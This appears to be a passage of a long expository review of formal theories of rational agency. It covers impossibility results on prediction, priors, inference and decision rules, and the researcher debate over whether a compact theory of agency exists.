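| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Partly: covers choices of action among similar agents | Nearly: as for AIXI, with evidential reasoning built in | No | Unproven, and it inherits EDT's difficulties |
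| Coalitional agency | Intended to, at every scale | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown |

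## Theorems that limit any single theory

None of these candidates meets all four demands. A better one might turn up, but several theorems limit how good it could be. Each theorem has exceptions, which show where a compact theory might still work.

### No simple program predicts every simple sequence

The universal predictor inside AIXI takes a line or two to define, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as general and simple. In his setting, a predictor is a program with unlimited time and memory that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Each sequence can be generated by some program, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program.

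Every predictor of this kind fails completely on some sequence. To construct the sequence, find out what the predictor will guess, write down the opposite bit, and repeat. Suppose the predictor starts by guessing 0 and after that always guesses that the last bit will come up again:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

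The sequence is 101010…, which is very easy to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. A better predictor could look up the last time the current bit appeared and guess that the same bit will follow it again (or 0, if the current bit is new). It makes only two mistakes on 101010…. But the same construction applied to the better predictor gives 11011001100…, where the block 1100 repeats forever after the first three bits, and the better predictor gets every bit of that wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help much either. A program can simulate the predictor, estimate its probabilities and write down whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

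The program that generates the contrary sequence consists of the predictor plus some fixed instructions for flipping its guesses. If those instructions take 50 bits, then a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must be at least about *n* bits long. Wyeth's half-page algorithm would be perhaps 12,000 bits long, so as a predictor it would fail on some sequence not much more complex than that.

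Legg also showed that predictors of about the minimum length exist. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that generate endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, waits until *h* of them have produced enough output to cover the next bit, and copies one that agrees with the data so far. Eventually only the *h* programs with endless output can produce enough bits, and the predictor stops making mistakes. The number *h* takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and the rest is a short recipe. So one could say that the principle is elegant and the complexity is all in *h*. But no program can compute *h* for every *n*, so this is little help in building the predictor.

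Gödel's theorem limits which programs can be proved to be powerful predictors. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic fails to prove some true statements. Suppose you want a predictor for all sequences of complexity up to a million, together with a proof that it works. You could write a program that searches the proofs in your system until it finds one of the form "program *p* learns all sequences of complexity up to a million", and then outputs *p*. The axioms and search instructions might take 1,000 bits, and writing "a million" about 20 more. If the search succeeded, 1,020 bits would be enough to specify *p*. But a program that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about a million, so the search can't succeed, and the system contains no such proof for any program. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming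 language, such proofs don't exist beyond a complexity in the order of 1,000. He concluded that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to be mainly experimental.

A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity. Legg proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first *n* bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once *n* is large enough. For *n* = 300, that limit is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take too many steps for anyone to compute in practice.

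This is less reassuring for agents whose own time is limited, because Legg's short predictor is also impossibly slow. A fast predictor still has a contrary sequence, which takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor's guesses. There is no obvious reason for that sequence to arise naturally, but an opponent who can simulate the agent might produce it. Legg thought the way forward was probably to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

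### A prior can keep an agent from ever learning

Legg's theorem is about computable predictors, so it doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI's weakness is that it depends on the choice of programming language. This choice does little harm to an agent that only has to predict, because changing the language changes the length of every program, and therefore the bound on the number of errors, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent that acts learns only about the things it tries.

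Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, call the ordinary universal prior ξ, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is still a universal prior, since it gives every computable environment some weight.

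For example, suppose π is "stay in this room", where the agent gets an average reward of 0.3, and the next room would give it 1. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives hell a probability of about 0.99. Even if it is sure that leaving would bring the maximum reward if hell did not exist, its expected reward for leaving is only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so it stays. While it stays, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it observes, so no observation ever changes their relative weights. It would leave only if it came to expect a reward of 0.01 or less from staying.

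The same trick works for almost any task. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for this policy, it gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half. They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime. In the programming language that defines this prior, every program starts with a key that scrambles the agent's actions, and all keys are equally likely. Every action then has the same prospects, so every policy is optimal.

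These agents act rationally given their own beliefs. Someone who was 99 percent sure that leaving the room meant hell should stay in it. Anyone who objects to the agents' behaviour therefore has to object to the prior and explain what is wrong with it.

Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but a natural one is surprisingly hard to define. One proposal requires that the language and some reference language can simulate each other using short programs. The dogmatic language can meet this requirement. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits in the dogmatic language, and simulating the dogmatic language in the ordinary one mostly requires a description of the policy, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". The proposal also doesn't settle which reference language to use. Markus Müller tried letting languages simulate one another at random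 and counting as natural those that come up most often in the long run, but the process has no stable distribution. Changing the set of environments doesn't solve the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to sets that don't contain ν's model, the mixture ξ. The extended construction pairs each environment with a twin that sends agents to hell if they deviate from the policy, and gives the twin far more weight.

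A standard of success defined without a prior would avoid these problems. Pareto optimality is defined without one, but it doesn't distinguish between policies here. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too.

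Suppose a foolish policy always turns left, and someone claims that a clever policy dominates it. The two policies must differ somewhere, say at the third junction, where the clever one turns right. In an environment that treats both the same up to that junction, then gives a reward of 1 forever for turning left there and 0 forever for turning right, the clever policy does worse, so it doesn't dominate the foolish one. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment", and every policy has one against every rival. It is always computable, because a program only needs to store a short history and a single action. Giving buddy environments very little weight seems reasonable because they are contrived, but weighting environments requires a prior, which Pareto optimality was supposed to avoid.

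The same dependence affects Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI scores close to the minimum if its prior is dogmatic in the wrong way. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

These results show that bad priors exist, not that ordinary ones are bad. The threat of hell also fails in some cases. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by future punishment, and AIXI with this horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. The threat also can't be carried out in an ergodic Markov decision process, where the agent can always reach any state from any other. In such environments, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead approaches the best possible performance.

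An agent could also explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever language it starts with. But it has to try actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Worse, an agent can meet this performance standard by falling into a trap, since the best policy available afterwards may be easy to find and earn almost no reward. Leike and Hutter therefore left open what a good standard for general agents would be.

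### Some problems are too hard to compute

A more basic problem for bounded agents is that applying even an agreed prior can take too long. A Bayesian network is a common way to write down a complicated set of beliefs. It is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its "parents", and a table of each variable's probabilities given its parents' values. For the student, "pass" would have two parents, "hard" and "study". Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews known results on how much computation this requires.

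Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for every network would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)" can be encoded by treating A, B and C as independent fair coins, adding a variable for each bracket that is true exactly when the bracket is true, and adding a final variable that is true when both brackets are true. Four of the eight combinations of A, B and C satisfy the formula, so the final variable is true with probability 0.5. If no combination satisfied it, the probability would be 0. Computing this probability therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution. You can check all eight combinations by hand, but a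 formula with 300 coins has 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate answers are, in general, no easier to compute. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two, for example, is zero only when the true probability is zero, so it still shows whether the formula has a solution. Estimates within 0.1 would also be enough if you could get them for conditional probabilities. You could estimate how likely A is to be true given that the formula is true, fix A at its likelier value, do the same for B and then C, and end up with a solution if there is one. Using random numbers doesn't remove the difficulty, on assumptions that complexity theorists generally accept.

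These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't establish how often the hard networks come up. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a ratio, which is the highest probability it can have, depending on the variable's parents, divided by the lowest. The method is fast as long as the largest of these ratios grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the network. The student's chance of passing ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so its ratio is 9. In the network that encodes a formula, the brackets are either certain or impossible given the coins, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins identifies this determinism as the problem. The method therefore helps with noisy problems such as medical diagnosis, but less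 with problems that have strict rules.

Planning can be harder still. For example, suppose a sailor in thick fog can give steering orders but can't see where the ship is. He knows the probability that each order will move the ship from one place to another, and wants to know whether any sequence of orders has more than a 90 percent chance of reaching the harbour. He can calculate the chance for any given sequence, so if a good enough one exists, he will eventually find it by trying them all in order of length. If none exists, he may search for ever.

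Madani, Hanks and Condon, in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every planning problem of this kind, however long it runs. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a finite number of states. The earlier result was that no program can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. The sailor's orders correspond to the letters and the ship's positions to the states. The number of states is finite, but the probabilities over them can take infinitely many values, which is enough to encode the steps of any computation.

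The result also covers agents with partial observations, and agents that maximise total, discounted or average reward. Madani and colleagues report that it carries over to approximation problems, but discounting does help with one kind of approximation. Suppose an agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Rewards after step 100 are then worth less than 0.0003 in total, out of a possible 10. The agent can ignore them and search the finite set of 100-step plans. But with ten possible orders at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such plans even if the agent can't see anything, so this search is possible only in principle.

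According to the later *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the difficulty comes from combining an infinite or unspecified horizon with only probabilistic information about the current state. If the sailor has to arrive within 50 orders, the number of plans is finite. If the fog lifts, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. For average rewards, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* places the remaining cases in the classes EXP and NEXP, where a program can always find the answer but may need exponential time or longer.

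The best method for a bounded agent seems to depend on the special features of its problem. A defender of Bayesianism can fairly say that the right probability is still right even if nobody can calculate it, but this defends the ideal without helping the bounded agent.

### No ranking of acts satisfies every intuition

More computing power would not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem. R. A. Briggs argued in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) that this kind of disagreement is no accident. Briggs discusses CDT, EDT and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which scores an act by how it compares with the alternatives in each state of the world. Each theory seems to go wrong in some cases where the other two seem to get it right. EDT has trouble with medical cases like the one about the kitten and the parasite, and CDT has trouble with cases like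 those Andy Egan described in 2007.

*Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example of Egan's type. Death plans to meet you tomorrow. He is an extremely reliable predictor and will be waiting in whichever city he expects you to be in. You can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus. You would much rather avoid him, but if you must die, you would prefer to die in Aleppo, where your friends and family are.

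| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If the prediction is practically certain, staying has a value of 100 under EDT and going has a value of 0, so you should stay, and most people would probably agree. Under CDT, what you should do depends on where you thought Death was before you decided. If you gave Aleppo a probability above 0.55, you should go to Damascus. But as soon as you decide to go, you have excellent evidence that Death is in Damascus.

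Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves. These selves want the same things, but each knows which act it chose, so their beliefs about the world differ. In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box thinks the opaque box held the million and that taking both would have brought $1,000 more. The self who took both thinks the opaque box was empty, and is glad to have the $1,000. They agree that taking both boxes is better. In the Damascus case, each self wishes it had made the other choice, so the vote is split.

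Briggs sets out two conditions that an adequate decision rule must meet, and proves that no rule can meet both. A simpler example, which is not Briggs's proof, shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a rule has to rank the available acts from best to worst, subject to two conditions:

- Unanimity: if every future self thinks that act X brings more than act Y, X ranks above Y.
- Own prospects: if the future selves disagree about X and Y, the higher rank goes to the act whose chooser expects to get more from it.

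Unanimity supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the condition about own prospects supports staying in Aleppo. Now suppose you can take only a red box, take a blue box, or take the red box along with a coin worth 1. An infallible being has predicted your choice. It put 6 in the red box if it expected you to take only that box, and 3 in the blue box if it expected you to take the blue one.

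| | Expected red only | Expected red and coin | Expected blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and coin | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Everyone agrees that red and coin is better than red only, so it must rank higher. The future selves disagree about red only versus blue. The chooser of red only expects 6 and the chooser of blue expects 3, so red only ranks above blue. The future selves also disagree about blue versus red and coin. The chooser of red and coin expects only 1, so blue ranks above it. The ranking is therefore circular, as can happen in majority voting with three candidates.

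CDT and EDT avoid the circle because each gives up one of the conditions. EDT ranks "red only" first and violates unanimity. Any theory that chooses the best policy before the being makes its prediction does the same. CDT always respects unanimity, but it can violate the own-prospects condition, as in the Damascus case.

In a LessWrong discussion, *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, one reader pointed out that many voting paradoxes disappear if voters can express how strongly they prefer one option to another. Another replied that Briggs's result also applies to theories that use this information. The example with the boxes supports the reply, since the condition about own prospects compares amounts and the circle remains. A further objection was that Briggs's test doesn't distinguish CDT from a rule that always picks the worst option, since both fail. That is true, but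 the conditions are only meant to be necessary. Two rules can both fail without being equally bad, so there may still be a best rule. It will have to contradict an intuition that many people find compelling, though someone already sure about Newcomb's problem may not mind.

The disagreement may also be rarer than the literature suggests. Briggs argues that most decisions are like elections in which all the voters have the same preferences, so every plausible rule gives the same answer. *Tournament Decision Theory* makes a similar point about ordinary decisions, such as the student's choice about studying. Briggs also relies on the "tickle defence", which concerns agents who know their own inclinations. If someone feels the urge to pet the kitten, that urge is already evidence that they have the parasite. Petting the kitten adds no further evidence, so EDT and CDT both allow it.

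### What the theorems leave room for

The theorems exclude three different things, and each leaves room for a theory with narrower scope.

| What the theorems exclude | Results | Where a positive result is available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A computable method that works for every problem | Legg; hardness of inference and planning | Sequences that don't take too long to generate; networks without extreme probabilities; planning with a fixed horizon or a visible state |
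| An objective standard of success for all computable environments | Leike and Hutter on priors and Pareto optimality | Environments where no mistake is permanent |
| A decision rule that satisfies every intuition | Briggs's impossibility theorem | Decisions in which all future selves agree |

Someone who wants a unified theory could accept all of these limits by treating the theory as an ideal that no computer can follow, admitting that it depends on a prior, and rejecting either unanimity or the condition that conflicts with it. The resulting theory might still be short and cover every problem, but it would not meet the requirement that bounded agents can use it. Two people who accepted it could also start with different priors and never agree.

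None of the theorems rules out a compact theory for a restricted class of agents. But the restrictions have to fit the agent, and an agent may meet some of those in the table but not others. For example, an agent that can die can make an irreversible mistake, so the guarantee for ergodic environments doesn't apply to it, even if all its networks are easy and nobody is trying to predict its actions.

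## Whether the failures point to a better theory

The failures of existing theories could mean that nobody has found the right theory yet, or that there is no simple theory to find. People who agree about each failure still disagree about which explanation is right, and the theorems don't settle the question.

### Momentum and fitness

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the debate, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum has an equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits. Thick fur helps in the Arctic and harms in the Sahara, and a full account of fitness would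 have to describe the whole animal and its environment.

At the time, Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, mainly because every known example of intelligence is messy, including human brains and artificial neural networks. He admitted that people cope with many problems evolution never prepared them for, which seems to favour realism. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to formalise.

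Vanessa Kosoy objected that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that mathematical theories of evolution exist. She said nobody should expect a simple equation for a particular species, because each species is an arbitrary product of its history. She also argued from Occam's razor that a general theory of planets should be simpler than a full description of the Earth, and that a theory of rationality is more general still, since it covers how to form theories of anything. Ngo replied that this mostly restated the disagreement. He could imagine a world in which her claim was false, and he said that most human reasoning links vague concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. He added that a correct theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build better birds. Another reader pointed out that engineers build aircraft that outperform birds without understanding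 most of how birds work.

The comparison with fitness may help the realists more than Ngo intended. Suppose a share *p* of a population of bacteria carries a mutation, its carriers leave *w* offspring on average, and the average for the whole population is W. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / W

If 10 percent carry the mutation and they leave 5 percent more offspring than the rest, the share rises to about 10.4 percent. The equation is Bayes' rule with different labels. The old share corresponds to the prior, *w* to the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis, and W to the overall probability of the evidence. The equation is short and general because it takes *w* as given, and all the complications are in *w*. Expected utility theory similarly takes the prior and the utilities as given. So a subject can have a short law whose inputs nobody can simplify, and the question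 for rationality is whether the missing pieces belong to the law or to the inputs.

### What the word "realism" obscured

Several critics thought Ngo had misidentified the source of the disagreement. Abram Demski said that even accepting a strong anti-realism about rationality wouldn't much change his view of whether research on agency was worthwhile. Another researcher didn't believe in a "true" rationality or decision theory. He worked on the subject because he was still confused about the things people use those words to describe.

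The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more concerned with whether a theory would be precise enough to use. A programmer can ignore the physics of transistors because chips follow their specifications almost perfectly, and other people can then build on the programmer's work. Less precise theories don't support such towers. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs Shah's case from three premises:

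- It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
- Advanced AI systems are at least two levels above any mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world.
- Such theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Judging by the page, Demski would reject the third premise, while some of his colleagues would reject the first. Someone could accept all three and still believe that a compact theory exists. Shah and Demski also disagreed about what anti-realism means. Shah took it to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as the theory of liberalism.

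Ngo has since largely reversed his view. In a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In 2018 he had used sociology to make the opposite point. A reader had argued that the people who eventually explained the planets' orbits were heirs of those who insisted on perfect circles, not of those who said that nature was too messy for equations. Ngo answered that sociologists who study happiness might waste a long time on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions. His change of mind doesn't refute that answer, and when someone asked for a write-up of his reasons, he had no full account to offer and linked the closest thing he had.

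### Anomalies as clues

Wyeth published *We are confused about agency* on 17 February 2026. The title is a slogan among researchers who want more mathematical work on agents before anyone builds much more powerful AI, and Wyeth thinks it is misleading. To him, "confused" suggests that people lack even the concepts they need to begin. But statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. He concluded that agency may be intricate rather than confusing. He later reminded a reader that he was only about 65 percent confident that "confused" is the wrong description. He also said he hadn't studied all these fields deeply enough to see how they connect.

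Ngo replied that Wyeth had misunderstood the slogan, which Ngo doesn't take to mean that the subject has no paradigm. Alex_Altair and Elizabeth note that people often call the field pre-paradigmatic, but expected utility theory meets one definition of a paradigm that they consider, a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. Ngo claims that this paradigm has anomalies and limitations, which suggest that a much better one exists. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four groups of these problems: how an agent that is part of the world should choose, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can rely on its successors, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. Ngo thinks researchers should follow the clearest anomalies, even if others look more relevant to AI safety.

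Wyeth answered that flaws in a theory don't always mean there is a better one. He expects different aspects of bounded agents' behaviour to need different models, with some shared principles and constraints. Ngo then accepted that his argument relied on there being a clean new paradigm for bounded agents. He said he hadn't previously recognised this as their main disagreement.

Using different models for different purposes has its own problems. The philosopher David Lewis noticed that he believed Nassau Street runs roughly east–west, the nearby railway runs roughly north–south, and the two are roughly parallel. These can't all be true, so coherent probabilities for them add up to at most 2, and Lewis couldn't be 90 percent sure of each. Daniel Greco, who defends the use of many partial models in philosophy, holds that Lewis has a single consistent set of beliefs, but that the set depends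 on the modeller's purposes. Roussos, in the review *Daniel Greco, Idealization in Epistemology*, objects that this leads to a kind of anti-realism about mental states and fits badly with the stricter views Greco takes elsewhere. The models can also conflict in practice. If Lewis wants to know whether driving along Nassau Street will take him across the railway, his beliefs about directions imply that it may, but his belief that the two are parallel implies that it won't. He needs a rule for combining the models, and a theory with enough such rules starts to look like a unified one.

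Psychologists already work with several frameworks. *Rethinking rationality*, by Pothos and Pleskac, lists adaptive heuristics, Bayesian theory, quantum theory, resource rationality and the probabilistic language of thought. Wyeth would expect a list like this, but so would someone who thinks the field's unifying theory has yet to be found.

### The limit argument

Another commenter under Wyeth's essay argued that the expectation of a deeper theory isn't unique to physics. In his experience, flaws in a paradigm usually mean that a better one exists, which includes the old one as a special case. So a comprehensive theory of agents with a computing bound *b* is probably wrong if it doesn't become the theory of unbounded agents as *b* grows without limit.

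Momentum itself is an example. Newton's formula is *mv*, and Einstein's is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At 1 percent of the speed of light the two differ by about 0.005 percent, and at 90 percent Einstein's value is about 2.3 times Newton's. Any replacement for Newton's formula had to agree with it at low speeds, where it was known to work.

Wyeth accepted the condition but said it shows only what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to be like, not that one exists. The commenter answered that he was explaining his expectations, not offering a proof, and that he thought the two of them disagreed about priors.

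Even as a constraint, the condition is weaker than it looks. An ideal chess player with unlimited time is easy to define. It examines every possible continuation to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Suppose two programs search as far as their time allows and then judge the positions they reach, one by counting pieces and the other with a large neural network. With enough time, both become the ideal player, because their searches reach the end of the game and they no longer need to judge unfinished positions. So you can't tell from the limit which program is better in a real match. Legg's theorem is another reason for caution, since the ideal predictor has a short definition but computable predictors have to get longer as they get more general.

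Wyeth says that his doubts come partly from theoretical computer science. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* he praises Alan Turing's model of computation because the details of the machine don't matter. Changing the number of symbols, the shape of the tape or even the whole formalism leaves the same set of computable functions. The choice of machine matters more when we count the steps a computation takes. To check whether a string of *n* letters reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to *n*², because it has to keep moving back and forth between the ends of the string. A machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to *n*. For a million letters, that is roughly a trillion steps with one tape and a million with two.

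The usual models of computation can still simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so they agree about which problems take polynomial time. But this doesn't give you the best algorithm for a particular problem. In the 2018 debate, one commenter observed that algorithms don't generally get simpler as they get better. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps and can be described in a sentence. A cleverer one takes about *n*^2.8, and the methods near *n*^2.4 are far more complicated. Kosoy replied that if you only want any polynomial-time method, the simple one will do. If bounded rationality is like bounded computation, there may be elegant results about what is roughly achievable but no elegant account of the best way for a given agent to think.

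### Physics before Einstein

Ngo also offered an analogy to bad advice that physicists could have received before Einstein. If they had said that they were confused about space and time, someone could have replied that many equations already used these concepts successfully, and that they should work on whichever confusions mattered for practical problems.

Wyeth called the analogy tortured. Einstein started from a specific problem, that the speed of light is the same for observers moving at different speeds, and his answer closely fits that problem. Wyeth said that Ngo's argument would work better if a metaphysician had invented relativity by thinking about time from first principles. The commenter who had made the limit argument replied that some of Einstein's work looks a lot like that. Einstein asked what it means for two distant clocks to agree. If a flash of light leaves clock A at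 noon, reflects off clock B and returns to A at two seconds past noon, then B agrees with A if B showed one second past noon when the flash arrived. Observers in relative motion who use this procedure will disagree about which events are simultaneous. Both descriptions seem fair, since Einstein had a specific anomaly and solved it by examining a concept that others took for granted.

Astronomy is a better test of whether anomalies point to new theories. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet could be responsible. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, so Newton's theory did not need to change. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, by about 43 arcseconds a century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet. No such planet existed, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Nobody could have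 known in advance which anomaly required a new theory.

Some anomalies in the theory of rationality may be like the one in Uranus's orbit, which was resolved without a new theory. The tickle defence handles some of the medical cases without replacing evidential decision theory, and reflective oracles let AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like itself. The time and effort that thinking takes is a better candidate for an anomaly that needs a new theory, as Mercury's orbit did, because idealised theories leave it out. An agent that calculates how long to deliberate also spends time on that calculation, and then has to decide how long to spend on it.

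Wyeth also replied that scientific revolutions are the wrong model for AI safety, which he regards as an engineering problem like landing on the moon. The commenter answered that, by that analogy, the field has got about as far as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, published in 1903, 66 years before the landing. Wyeth agreed that an engineering project can have scientific subproblems. This part of the exchange is about what to work on, so someone could agree with Wyeth here even if Ngo is right that a better theory exists.

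### Biology before Darwin

Wyeth prefers to compare agency with life. Biology has general principles such as natural selection, widely shared features such as DNA, limits set by thermodynamics, and a great variety of mechanisms. He thinks agents are similar. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), granted that this was perhaps the best analogy available, but argued that someone who had never heard of natural selection, or of the networks through which genes switch each other on and off, would lack fundamental concepts for understanding life. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature, so a large literature on agency isn't much evidence that its concepts are adequate.

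Wyeth answered that early biologists lacked even partial answers to central questions, such as where species come from. He suspects that the current understanding of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, though he said he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. He also suggested that biologists had only a partial answer for a short time, because Lamarck, who provided one, was a contemporary of Darwin. This argument is weak, because Lamarck published his main account of evolution in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Biologists therefore had a partial answer that was largely wrong for half a century. Wyeth wondered whether, by his current standards, he would have mistaken Lamarck's explanation for a well-developed theory.

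Benson-Tilsen thinks that people can make this mistake at any stage. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist could have felt that the confusion was over. Biologists in 1900 didn't know about gene networks, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that biologists in 2026 are still missing something fundamental. This is a good reason for humility, but it applies to every science at all times, so we can't use it to judge how far the theory of agency has to go. Darwin's success is also an ambiguous precedent, because his theory was a huge simplification but biologists still had to study each organism separately.

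### Compression without a complete theory

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Wyeth that there won't be an elegant *complete* theory of bounded rationality, but he doesn't think this matters much. A laptop's operating system has to handle a keyboard, a screen, wifi and several kinds of memory, and no insight will remove that complexity. But the system is organised in layers and uses general algorithms, so it is far easier to understand than a mass of unstructured machine code. A theory of agency could compress the important parts in the same way and leave the rest as detail.

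Wyeth in turn thinks we can build a picture of agency that explains it about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps slightly worse. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar and wondered whether they disagreed at all. They agreed that such a picture would not be enough for alignment, but disagreed about how to get the rest. Wyeth thinks it is a strategic mistake to try to work out what a mind is when you want to know what trust is. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think you can understand anything that important about a mind without understanding minds, because you won't know which of its features will last. The CDT agent that expects a predictor to examine it, for example, rewrites itself beforehand, so anyone who studied its original way of deciding would have studied something it was about to discard.

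Wyeth had asked what would count as the core of a theory of agency. If it includes Bayesian updating, why not the rest of statistics? Agents invent theories, so a theory of agents tends to absorb everything. Benson-Tilsen answered that the core is whatever a mind converges on over time, whatever determines its ultimate effects, and whatever remains when it modifies itself. Wyeth pointed out that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. Programmers can write programs that they can verify, although no method can verify every program. Benson-Tilsen accepted that people need to design only one mind that works, but he doubted that they could do it without understanding minds more generally, though he said he didn't know how much more.

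### What would change their minds

The participants mostly argued from their expectations, but each position implies some evidence that would count against it. Wyeth should change his mind if someone produced a short theory that gave bounded agents correct and new advice, for example about when to stop deliberating, and the same advice for very different machines. He has said that the more he studies rationality, the better existing work looks, so repeated disappointment with that work should also shift his view. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* he admitted that his reasoning may be motivated, because he worries that the situation can't be won if he is wrong. He also accepted that some decision theories he finds confusing may have clean versions he doesn't know about.

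Ngo should become less confident if researchers resolved the anomalies one at a time, with unrelated repairs. A theorem could also reduce Ngo's confidence if it showed that the best bounded agent depends on the details of its hardware and surroundings in ways that no short principle captures. Legg's theorem is a step in this direction, but only for prediction. The absence of a new paradigm is weaker evidence, since physicists worked with Newton's theory for more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

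The discovery hardest to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's view would be a good account of trust that didn't rely on a general theory of minds and still held after the agent had rewritten itself. Wyeth's strategy is to look for such accounts. If the attempts kept failing for the same reason, that reason would be a good place to look for the missing theory.

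## How to choose a subproblem worth analysing

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth's fallback is to analyse the subproblems of agency that matter most or keep coming up. Many problems meet that description, but few of them can be pulled out of their surroundings and solved alone. A researcher can look for those few in four steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
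2. List the problems that very different kinds of agent run into.
3. Keep those that can be stated without first solving the others.
4. Write down the assumptions that separate the problem from everything else.

The purpose comes first because the list of subproblems depends on it. In *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced an agenda on designing reliable agents, with supporting papers on six problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, with eight research areas, on how to make *learning* systems act in their operators' interests. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two.

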